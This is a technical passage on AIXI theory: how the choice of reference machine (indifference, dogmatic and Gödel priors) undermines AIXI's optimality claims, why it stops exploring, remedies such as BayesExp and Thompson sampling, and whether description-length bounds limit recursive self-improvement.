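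A predictor can suffer a similar loss. If the extra bits flipped the first $m$ bits of a program's output, Solomonoff's method would give even odds on each of those bits and could start learning only afterwards. The indifference prior is therefore mainly a problem for short-lived agents. The other construction can harm even an agent that lives forever, because it relies on the agent getting no evidence about actions it doesn't take.

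### A machine that punishes every deviation

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as the universal mixture $\xi$ would for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 in every cycle for ever, which they call hell. They then form a new mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

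This is called the dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology $\pi$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is any small positive number.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing environment gets a weight of 0.5 and the old mixture gets 0.05. The new mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight. As in the toy decision, only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can divide both by their sum, which gives the punishing environment a share of 10/11 and the old mixture 1/11.

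By the theorem, the action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one in every history where the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and the value of continuing to follow it, under the old mixture, is above $\varepsilon$. The proof for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is as follows.

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, the punishing environment and the old mixture give every percept the same probability. Each new percept multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at ten to one. The punishing environment has a share of 1/1.1, about 0.909, after one cycle and after a million.
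2. If the agent continues to follow $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards. The expected value is therefore the one that the old mixture gives, which is above 0.1 by assumption.
3. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in the punishing environment. Under the old mixture it can get at most 1, and that mixture has a share of only 0.1/1.1. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.091, whatever the agent does afterwards.
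4. Since 0.1 is more than 0.091, AIXI takes the action of $\pi$. The new history again follows $\pi$, so the same argument applies in the next cycle.

For any other $\varepsilon$, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is always less than $\varepsilon$.

The toy decision with programs X, Y and Z shows the effect. With one cycle remaining, AIXI preferred left because its expected reward was 4/11, compared with 3/11 for right. Now let $\pi$ be the policy that presses right.

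| Action | In the punishing environment (share 10/11) | Under the old mixture (share 1/11) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as $\pi$ does | 3/11 | 3/11 | 0.27 |
| Left | 0 | 4/11 | 0.03 |

AIXI now presses right, by a wide margin, although it has learned nothing new about either button.

AIXI abandons $\pi$ only if it comes to expect very little reward from it, as it would if rewards became scarce. It then has little to lose by trying something else. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can prefer a deviation only if the deviation's value under the old mixture is more than eleven times that of $\pi$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises this factor. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, AIXI would keep following a policy that yielded almost no reward.

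The thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes the software behind the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues, tests this idea in a small experiment. The agent starts in a corner and believes that the neighbouring squares are very likely, but not certain, to be traps. In a trap it would lose 5 points every cycle forever, while waiting loses it only 1 point per cycle. The agent stays in the corner for the whole run and collects no positive reward, although the maze contains no traps. Since the researchers put the bias in by hand, the run illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often such a bias would arise by accident.

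Unlike AIXI, the maze agent considers only a short list of hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof for such cases, in which every environment on the list has its own punishing twin. According to the thesis, any Bayesian agent is vulnerable if its hypotheses include environments from which it cannot recover and someone is free to choose the weights. An agent whose hypotheses include no permanent traps can still be vulnerable if its horizon stays bounded, because a punishment that lasts longer than the horizon deters it as well as an endless one.

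### Wrong answers from an agent that knows the right ones

Suppose an environment shows a computable sequence one bit at a time and gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let $\pi$ be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI guesses as $\pi$ does, so Leike and Hutter conclude that random guessing outperforms it.

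AIXI still learns the sequence. A wrong guess reveals the correct bit, so its mixture soon predicts the sequence almost perfectly. Under the old mixture, answering correctly from then on is worth nearly 1. But the old mixture has a weight of only 1/11, so a correct answer that deviates from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.091. With a discount factor of 0.9, following $\pi$ is worth between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct guess comes. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ even when its own model predicts that $\pi$'s answer is wrong.

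Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI escapes if it cares only about the next reward. In a cycle where $\pi$ gives a wrong answer, the agent has learned to expect a reward near 0 from following $\pi$, and it ignores punishment in later cycles. It therefore tries the other answer and receives 1, which rules out the punishing environment. Hutter had already shown that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a horizon of one cycle.

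The same prior can keep AIXI on one slot machine forever. If the first machine pays 0.2 on average and the second pays 0.9, an agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ that starts on the first will stay there. In a maze, AIXI can get stuck walking in any circle that brings some reward.

### Imitating any computable policy

AIXI could still stop following a policy that yields no reward for a long time. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable universal mixture prevents this for all the cycles that significantly affect AIXI's value. They prove that for any computable policy $\pi$ and any margin, there is a universal mixture with which AIXI's value differs from that of $\pi$ by less than the margin in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

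As with the lookup table that comes close to AIXI, it is enough to match $\pi$ for the first $k$ cycles. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, $k$ is 22. There are finitely many possible histories up to cycle $k$, and in each of them $\pi$ has a positive expected reward under the old mixture, because some programs predict that rewards are about to begin. The smallest of these values is therefore above zero, so the dogmatic prior can use an $\varepsilon$ below it, and AIXI then follows $\pi$ for all $k$ cycles.

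This may need an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than 0.1. In the two-button box, with three possible rewards and no other observations, a list of 22 rewards takes about 35 bits to write. So for any such list, a program of about $35+c$ bits can output the list and then give reward 1 forever, where $c$ does not depend on the list. While this program fits the history, its weight in the old mixture never falls below its original weight. The expected value of $\pi$ therefore never falls below about $2^{-(35+c)}$ during the 22 cycles, and a slightly smaller $\varepsilon$ is enough.

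If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every policy $\pi$ there is a reference machine on which AIXI follows $\pi$ exactly until the end of its life. The policy need not be computable, because a finite table can store all the actions that matter. The indifference prior makes all policies optimal on a single machine, whereas the dogmatic prior uses a different machine for each policy and makes that policy AIXI's only optimal behavior. For example, on a suitable machine AIXI is nearly the same as an agent that always does nothing.

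### A machine on which AIXItl verifies nothing

AIXItl has both problems and one of its own, because it runs only candidate programs proven never to overestimate their value. Leike's thesis uses this requirement to construct the "Gödel prior." The construction's formal logic is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

In cycle $k$, the new machine first spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would print an estimate of 2 in place of the candidate's own estimate, although no value can exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the candidate as the ordinary machine would. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always produce the same output.

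A proof that a candidate never overestimates its value would have to rule out the estimate of 2 in every cycle. That would prove Peano arithmetic consistent, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. AIXItl therefore finds no valid candidates, however high its limits on program length, running time and proof length. AIXI itself behaves as before, because the machine's output has not changed. A stronger logic could prove Peano arithmetic consistent, but a machine that searches the stronger logic for contradictions would cause the same problem.

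The thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and proposes instead running the limit-computable procedure for nearly optimal AIXI and stopping it after a fixed amount of computation. This is also computable and, unlike AIXItl, provably converges to AIXI as the amount of computation grows.

### How short the translators are

A machine this harmful need not be very different from an ordinary one. The invariance theorem measures the difference by the length of a translator, and the thesis gives upper bounds on that length for all three bad machines. In these bounds, $K(U)$ is the description length of the ordinary machine on itself, and "constant" means a number of bits that does not depend on the other quantities.

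| Bad machine | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)$ + constant |
| Dogmatic prior | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + constant |
| Gödel prior | 0 | $K(U)+K(\text{Peano arithmetic})$ + constant |

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic entry in the middle column is 4 bits. A dogmatic machine could read the first four bits of a program and run the rest as an ordinary program. Unless those four bits are 0000, it also checks every action against $\pi$ and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Ordinary programs then have 1/16 of the weight and punishing ones have 15/16. Deviating is worth at most 1/16, or 0.0625, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

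A 4-bit translator between reference machines raises the limit on a predictor's wrong guesses by at most four, but it can determine AIXI's actions for the rest of its life.

The last column shows the length of the bad machine's description on an ordinary machine. This includes a description of $\pi$, since the bad machine has to know which actions to punish. Rathmanner and Hutter propose accepting a machine as natural if an agreed machine has a short interpreter for it. This would exclude dogmas that take a million bits to state, but it would be much less effective against "always press left", which takes very few bits. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring short translators in both directions, but someone would still have to choose the agreed machine.

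An ordinary machine contains the same threats but gives them much less weight. The punishing environment for "always press left" is a program on that machine too. If it is 200 bits long, its share starts at about $2^{-200}$ and, by step 1 of the proof, stays the same while the agent presses left. A threat with so small a share cannot deter AIXI from any action with reasonable prospects. The dogmatic machine raises the share to 10/11. Leike and Hutter describe such choices as "unlucky or adversarial", and their proofs leave open whether a machine based on an ordinary programming language would have a comparable bias.

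They suggest that the bad machines can guide the search for a natural one, since a definition of "natural" should at least exclude them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines without first agreeing on a standard. His method moves at random from one universal machine to another, favoring machines that the current one can simulate with a short translator. If each machine's share of the visits settled in the long run, the machines with large shares would be the natural ones. The attempt failed because no such stable set of shares exists.

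## What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined", listed several senses in which it is optimal, and thought it was probably optimal in stronger senses too. In 2015 he and Leike wrote that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". They had found that every policy is optimal in one of those senses, and that optimality in another depends on the choice of reference machine.

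### A property that every policy has

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that if the class of environments includes all the computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always presses left and one that does nothing.

The proof starts with any policy $\pi$ and a challenger that earns more than $\pi$ in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history, since otherwise they would always earn the same. We can then build an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is that of $\pi$, and 0 forever otherwise. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of $\pi$. The challenger earns less than $\pi$ there. With a discount factor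 of 0.9, for example, if the two policies first differ in the fourth cycle, $\pi$ is ahead by 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.73. Since every challenger does worse than $\pi$ in some buddy environment, $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

A buddy environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not. It also has only finitely many states, so the result holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality can distinguish between policies only in a class that excludes some buddy environments.

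### Scoring an agent on another machine

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score if the score uses AIXI's own reference machine. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the mixture contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. Replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns this agent into a maximiser, so getting the lowest score is exactly as hard as getting the highest.

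Leike and Hutter conclude that, for any machine used to score agents, AIXI can be built on another machine that makes it score almost as badly as possible. This is because a lookup table can come within any chosen margin of the lowest score by copying the reward-minimising agent for long enough, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, including this table.

The examiner can also choose a machine on which a given AIXI scores badly. If AIXI's first action is to press left, the examiner can add an environment in which pressing left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture keeps 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Conversely, on a machine where AIXI imitates a policy of doing nothing, doing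 nothing scores almost the maximum.

A policy's scores on two machines are still related. If a $c$-bit translator lets the new machine run the old machine's programs, every environment keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of its weight, so every policy keeps at least $2^{-c}$ of its score. With a 4-bit translator, a policy that scores 0.8 on the old machine scores at least 0.05 on the new one, but with a 10,000-bit translator, the guaranteed score is practically zero.

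In their 2026 report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues claim only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, which remains true despite these results.

### Why AIXI stops exploring too early

A policy is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best achievable value in every environment of a class. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI meets this standard up to a small margin. The standard does not depend on weights, so changing the reference machine does not affect it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, reports Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI meets a weak version, in which the gap only has to vanish on average over time.

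Orseau (2010) disproved the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* by showing that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof, which a variant of the two-button box illustrates. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button jams the box, which gives no reward for a while and then works as before. Pressing it in cycle $t$ jams the box until the remaining rewards carry at most $1/t$ of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the jam lasts 44 cycles for a press in cycle 100 and 66 cycles for a press in cycle 1,000.

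1. Suppose that AIXI goes on pressing right from time to time for ever. Each press in cycle $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, so its expected value at these moments falls towards 0.
2. The real box has some weight $w$ in the mixture. Its share of the remaining weight never falls, because it is deterministic and always fits the history. Pressing left for ever is worth 0.5 in this box, so AIXI's expected value can never fall below $w/2$.
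3. These two statements contradict each other, so AIXI must stop pressing right after some cycle $t_0$.

A second box works in the same way until $t_0$, after which the right button gives a reward of 1 every time. AIXI's history is the same in both boxes, so it keeps pressing left for a reward of 0.5. The gap between its value and the best achievable value is 1/2 in every later cycle, so the average gap does not go to zero either.

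Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The effect requires only an agent that stops testing the alternative once it expects less reward from another test than from not testing, so it can occur without a threat of punishment or a strange machine. If $w$ is 1/1,000, AIXI's expected value never falls below 0.0005, but the value of pressing right is below 0.0005 from cycle 2,001 onwards.

No finite number of tests can establish that the right button will stay useless, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for long enough to cover nearly all the rewards that still matter to it. AIXI explores only if it expects exploring to increase its total discounted reward. Leike and Hutter attribute its insufficient exploration to discounting, which makes the agent start collecting rewards before it has learned enough to correct its prior.

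AIXI's decision to stop exploring is correct by its own standard, since stopping maximises expected reward given its beliefs. In a box that never changes, an agent that keeps testing the right button keeps losing rewards to jams. Genewein and colleagues, who include Orseau, say that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Orseau's proof shows that it can also stop when the environment still offers twice the reward it is getting.

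### What AIXI and similar agents still achieve

AIXI still predicts the results of its own behaviour correctly, such as the 0.5 from pressing left in the box that changes after $t_0$.

Agents that plan like AIXI have a stronger guarantee in a restricted class of environments. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the agent sees the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. One example is a board game against an opponent who always plays by the same fixed rule. Such a process is ergodic if the agent always returns to every state, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that in ergodic processes with finitely many states, an agent that maximises expected reward over a mixture of such processes is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided its horizon keeps growing.

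The horizon grows if, for example, the reward in cycle $t$ has a weight of $1/t^2$. At cycle 100, the agent then has to look about 900 cycles ahead to cover 90 per cent of the remaining weight, and at cycle 1,000 about 9,000. A rival could forget everything it has learned, explore from scratch for 1,000 cycles, and then act on what it found. This exploration would use up about 1 per cent of the remaining weight if it started at cycle 100,000, and about 0.01 per cent if it started at cycle 10 million.

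The agent has the highest expected reward over the mixture, so on average it loses no more than this rival. If the rival loses at most 0.0001 in every environment of the mixture and the true environment has a share of 1/20, the agent can lose at most 20 times 0.0001, or 0.002, there. As the horizon grows, this bound goes to zero.

Both conditions matter. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the rewards during 1,000 cycles of exploration would carry practically all the weight, however old the agent is, so a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in an ergodic process. The guarantee also does not cover AIXI itself, whose mixture includes environments with permanent traps. Even in an ergodic process, AIXI may avoid a useful action because it assigns probability to a trap that isn't there.

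### Choosing a better machine

AIXI's defenders can reply that the bad machines are contrived, since nobody would accidentally build a punishment for disobeying one particular policy into a programming language. People can also start with absurd beliefs that they never dare to test, and this is not usually considered an argument against reasoning from beliefs.

This is a reasonable defence against the dogmatic prior, but not a proof. Nobody has shown that an ordinary machine makes AIXI behave well, and nobody has yet defined "ordinary". Müller's random walk over universal machines did not supply a definition. His paper *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proves that the walk is transient, meaning that it eventually leaves every machine and never comes back.

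A limit on the length of translators would reduce the possible bias. If an ordinary machine can run another machine's programs with $c$ extra bits, no environment can have more than $2^c$ times its ordinary weight on the other machine. With a limit of 150 bits, the 200-bit environment that punishes every deviation from "always press left" would have a weight of at most $2^{-50}$ on every permitted machine, too little to deter AIXI. But 150 bits are fewer than 19 characters of text, and an interpreter for even a small programming language is much longer. A limit of 10,000 bits would admit some ordinary languages, but also the dogmatic machine. Any limit also leaves open which machine to measure from.

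Even a perfect solution would leave Orseau's result in place, because it holds for every reference machine.

### Agents that explore more

Another remedy is to change the agent. Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. At regular intervals it calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next horizon. If this amount exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon learning. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp never permanently stops exploring. In 2017 Leike and Hutter described a limit-computable version.

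Thompson sampling, which Aslanides and colleagues tested in their mazes, draws a hypothesis and acts on it for a whole horizon before drawing another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why this works when the environments are deterministic. Some hypotheses lead to a policy that is good in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict too much reward, and the agent finds this out when the reward doesn't arrive. A hypothesis that predicts too little reward may survive at first, but it loses weight whenever the agent draws a better one and earns more than it predicted.

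Thompson sampling also frees an agent from the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent has a one in eleven chance at each draw of acting on the ordinary part of the mixture, and the chance that this never happens in 50 draws is below 1 per cent. If the hypothesis it draws recommends a deviation and no punishment follows, the agent rules out the punishing environment.

These agents satisfy different versions of asymptotic optimality:

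| Version | What has to shrink to zero | Who achieves it among all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | No deterministic policy |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average gap over all cycles so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age |

No deterministic policy can achieve the strong version, because each test of a bad alternative reopens the gap, while an agent that stops testing may miss a change. BayesExp and Thompson sampling can both keep making serious mistakes forever, but BayesExp's mistakes must take up a shrinking share of the time, and Thompson sampling's must become less and less likely.

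The guarantees also don't limit how long an agent can perform badly. An agent that wastes its first billion cycles can still be asymptotically optimal. Even in simple problems, exploring can earn less than repeating an action known to be good. Suppose there are 101 slot machines, and the first is known to always pay 0.99. One of the other hundred always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always plays the first machine earns about 1 less than it would if it knew the best machine from the start. Thompson sampling tries the other machines one by one until it finds the best, and earns about 50 less on average.

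Traps are a more serious problem. In the box that locks on the first button pressed, an agent that presses the wrong button is asymptotically optimal from then on, because all its remaining actions are equally good. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to enter every trap, since any of them might contain something valuable. The thesis summarises this in a sentence suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

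The danger is smaller in environments where mistakes become easy to recover from as the agent gets older. In these environments, if the discounting meets some further conditions, the total reward Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per cycle goes to zero. With a constant discount factor, the assumption that mistakes become easy to recover from is very demanding, because the agent has to recover within the same short horizon however old it is. In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues still named Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality.

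### Training before the agent takes control

An operator could instead choose the agent's actions during an initial training phase. If the operator presses the forbidden button once and no punishment follows, AIXI rules out the punishing environment immediately. A theorem of Hutter's partly supports this idea. If another policy explores the environments well enough, an agent that plans as AIXI does will eventually act optimally on the history that policy produces.

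The thesis considers an agent that explores until a certain cycle and then maximises expected reward, but rejects this method because choosing the right cycle requires knowing the true environment. Training also cannot rule out a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far. If training lasts 1,000 cycles, a bad machine can give a high weight to an environment that starts to punish deviations in cycle 1,001, and adding this cycle number to the environment's program takes only a few more bits. On a more ordinary machine such environments have little weight, so training helps most when the prior is already reasonable.

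Traps also remain a problem, because the operator must not demonstrate a fatal action. A human operator usually knows enough to avoid the obvious traps, but that knowledge then comes from the human, as it did with the hand-chosen predicates.

### More data as a remedy

Genewein and colleagues write that in practice the choice of reference machine "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance", although people often consider it irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it.

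Choosing training data amounts to choosing a reference machine, so the practical question of what data to collect replaces the search for the one natural machine. Data from many sources also contain evidence about actions the agent has never taken. If the records show thousands of people pressing the right button without harm, an agent trained on them has little reason to expect harm from pressing it, and it learns this without taking any risk.

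However, the records cover only what somebody has tried and written down. For a new action, the agent still depends on how its training makes it generalise, and the suggestion includes no theorem limiting the possible bias. More data does not remove the good enough effect either. If every record of the right button dates from before the box changed, an agent that learns from these records will keep pressing left.

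## Does a short specification deliver capability?

Two arguments about intelligence start from description length and reach opposite conclusions. According to the argument from brevity, AIXI's one-line definition is evidence that intelligence is simple. According to the closed-program argument, programs that rewrite their own code without outside information can hardly become more capable, because their description lengths hardly grow.

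### The argument from brevity

Hutter wrote in 2003 that many AI researchers consider intelligence too complicated to condense into a few formulas. From a theoretical point of view he disagreed, because AIXI "is simple and seems to serve all needs". Step by step, the argument is:

1. AIXI has a one-line definition.
2. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible.
3. The most intelligent agent possible therefore has a short description, so intelligence is simple.

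Step 1 is true of the definition but not of any program, since no program computes AIXI. A definition of the best of something can be short even when what it defines is complicated. For example, "the shortest program that plays perfect chess in under a second per move" fits on one line, whether that program is ten thousand bits long or ten trillion, and the line does not help anyone find the program.

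AIXItl repairs step 1 by running every short program and following the one with the highest provable estimate of its own reward. Its length is a fixed amount of code plus the three limits on program length, running time and proof length. If these are 100 bits, a billion steps and 1,000 bits, writing them down takes 7 + 30 + 10 = 47 bits, plus a few more to separate them. Hutter infers that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, more slowly by an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor". A short agent such as AIXItl may therefore be enough for very high intelligence if we ignore computing time, provided that the program it has to match has high, provable estimates of its own value.

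Step 2 holds only relative to a reference machine, written $U$ in the equation. If $U$ gives a dogmatic prior, the same equation can define an agent that always presses left. A complete specification therefore has to include the machine. If an interpreter for a small programming language takes 10,000 bits, it adds about 1,250 characters, so the specification is still short.

Hutter agreed with his opponents about what to do in practice, writing that designers should provide special-purpose methods from the beginning, "probably many of them", to reduce the computation.

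### Programs that rewrite themselves

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system gets better at making itself better. He wanted a simulated environment where agents raise their own intelligence without outside help. He excluded genetic algorithms because the agents do not choose the test that decides which variants survive. As an argument against RSI, he noted that a Turing machine "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity", meaning one with a greater description length.

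Taken literally, the claim that a machine cannot print one with a longer description than its own is false. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc in which a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. This series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines have a description no longer than the first one's. Some machine in the series must therefore print one with a longer description than its own. The increase is tiny because only the model number changes.

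Later in 2008 Mahoney drafted a paper with exact definitions. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes them. A goal is a function that gives every output a score, and a program has the goal if its score rises with running time and never falls. A new version improves on an old one, roughly, if it gets higher scores in the same time. A self-improving program $P_1$ prints its successor $P_2$ when it receives a special input, $P_2$ prints $P_3$, and so on without end, with each version improving on the one before.

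Anyone who has the first version can produce version $n$ with a short loop. The loop runs the current version on the special input, puts the output in its place, and stops after $n-1$ rounds. A complete description of version $n$ therefore consists of $P_1$, the number $n$ and the code of the loop:

$$K(P_n)\le K(P_1)+K(n)+c$$

Here $c$ is the length of the loop, and $K(n)$ is about $\log_2 n$ bits plus a few to mark where the number ends, or about 30 bits for version one million. If the first version has a million bits, a million rewrites add about 0.003 per cent to the program's description length, apart from $c$. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's result as a limit that grows in proportion to $\log n$, and takes it to imply a "very limited amount of knowledge gain".

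The closed-program argument then runs as follows:

1. A program that rewrites itself receives no information from outside.
2. Its description length therefore grows by only about $\log_2 n$ bits over $n$ versions.
3. A program needs a longer description to know more, and it has to know more to become more capable.
4. Its capability therefore hardly grows.

Step 1 is true by definition, and the bound in step 2 is sound. The argument depends on step 3, which treats description length as a measure of capability.

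### More computation for a few extra bits

AIXItl is a counterexample to step 3. Raising its time limit $t$ from 2<sup>20</sup> steps, about a million, to 2<sup>60</sup>, about a billion billion, multiplies the computation per cycle, which is up to about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps, by 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion. The program grows by only one bit if it stores the limit as an exponent, because 20 takes five bits to write and 60 takes six. If it stores the limit in full, it grows by only 40 bits.

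The new agent does at least as well in Hutter's order, which compares provable estimates. Every candidate that finishes within 2<sup>20</sup> steps also finishes within 2<sup>60</sup>, so the highest estimate cannot fall, though it can rise. In the toy decision, AIXItl presses right if program X is too slow for any candidate to discover its reward. If discovering the reward takes 2<sup>30</sup> steps, AIXItl with the higher limit presses left, which has the higher expected reward.

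AIXItl can fit Mahoney's model of a program that prints its successors. Let version $n$ use the limits $l=n$ and $t=2^n$, with a proof limit that also grows, and let it print version $n+1$ on request. No version receives outside information, and by version $n$ the description has grown by about $\log_2 n$ bits, yet the provable estimates approach the best achievable value as the limits rise. Each cycle takes about $4^n$ steps. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, version 30 takes about a second for each action and version 50 takes 40,000 years, without counting the much longer search for proofs. Later versions soon take too long to be useful, and the bound on description length plays no part in this.

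In a September 2008 message, reproduced in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney conceded that under his definitions a self-rewriting program does not differ from a simple program that does better when given more time. He still wanted a narrower definition that would include, for example, books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers.

A defender of the argument could reply that more computing time is not self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) takes this view of hardware in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, arguing that a system becomes better at improving itself if it designs a faster kind of memory, but not if it buys more memory of the kind it already has. But this reply means giving up step 3, because it requires judging a change by what the system can do afterwards, regardless of the length of its description.

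Better algorithms can also come from inside a closed program. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has found a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. The proofs start from axioms in its initial code, so without input the bound applies to all its later versions, however much faster they are. Schmidhuber reported that no practical implementation existed yet.

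Closed self-improvement can also stop for reasons unrelated to the bound. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to its own code. In his illustration, the first round might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds the gain would be zero. In other cases the problem sets the limit, as in checkers, where a player that already has the best reply to every position has nothing left to improve.

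Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but then modifies its own code and solves the problem. The modification could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the agent it produces.

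This is correct if time does not matter. Consider a checkers program that plays badly when it has one second for each move. It spends ten years working out the best reply to every position, then prints a successor that looks the replies up. With one second for each move, the successor plays perfectly and the original still does not, although in Yampolskiy's sense the original could already play perfectly. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

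A comment on the forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, which answers a later version of the closed-program argument, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays far better after 10<sup>20</sup> games than after one, but its description is almost the same length, because the code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. McCabe similarly argues that the description of a billion PCs is probably not much longer than that of one PC, though a billion PCs can do far more.

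A successor can be both shorter and better. Another commenter on the post imagines a program that stores a hundred measured positions of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A program that fits a parabola predicts better and stores only the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity.

### What a closed program cannot find out

Without step 3, the bound still limits two things, one of which is knowledge of a particular world. Another comment on the forum post gives the simplest case, a tossed coin that is still covered. A program that does not know the result cannot build a more intelligent successor that knows it. The same is true of a street plan, a stranger's name or a random 100-bit password. A closed program can print every possible password, but it cannot tell which one is right.

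The extra $\log_2 n$ bits do not help here. De Blanc's machine eventually prints a descendant whose model number, written in binary, is the record of a million coin tosses. But it also prints every other number of that length, and picking out the right descendant requires already knowing the record.

*Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates the difference with a simulated universe. A program of a few hundred bits might contain the laws of physics and generate all of the universe's planets and civilisations. Describing the Earth alone would take far more bits, because the description has to specify which planet is meant. An observer who looks at the stars gains this kind of information about their own location.

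Most real agents take input from their environment, so experience can supply what their initial code lacks. In his list of arguments for recursive self-improvement, Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of knowledge, while the genome that specifies it has about 10<sup>7</sup> bits. By this estimate, an adult gets about a hundred times as much information from experience as from genes. McCabe considers the closed-program argument moot because the input to any real device has an enormous description length.

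Experience can come too late, however. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for ever, so it cannot learn to recharge by trial and error. Some of its knowledge must be built in, as reflexes are in animals, or learned in a protected childhood. Genewein and colleagues list similar limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, including incomplete knowledge and the time experiments take when no simulation is precise enough to replace them.

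Complete generality is the other thing that needs bits. By Legg's theorem, a closed program that starts with a million bits cannot turn into a predictor that learns every sequence generated by programs of up to two million bits, even if it rewrites itself a million times.

*Complexity and Intelligence* describes the same ceiling for the halting problem, since a program that solves it for all machines up to a certain size must be about that size itself. According to the essay, it does not follow that a longer description brings more ability, because random bits add length without adding skill. Real programs are probably nowhere near the ceiling, the essay argues, and it would be astonishing if a machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50.

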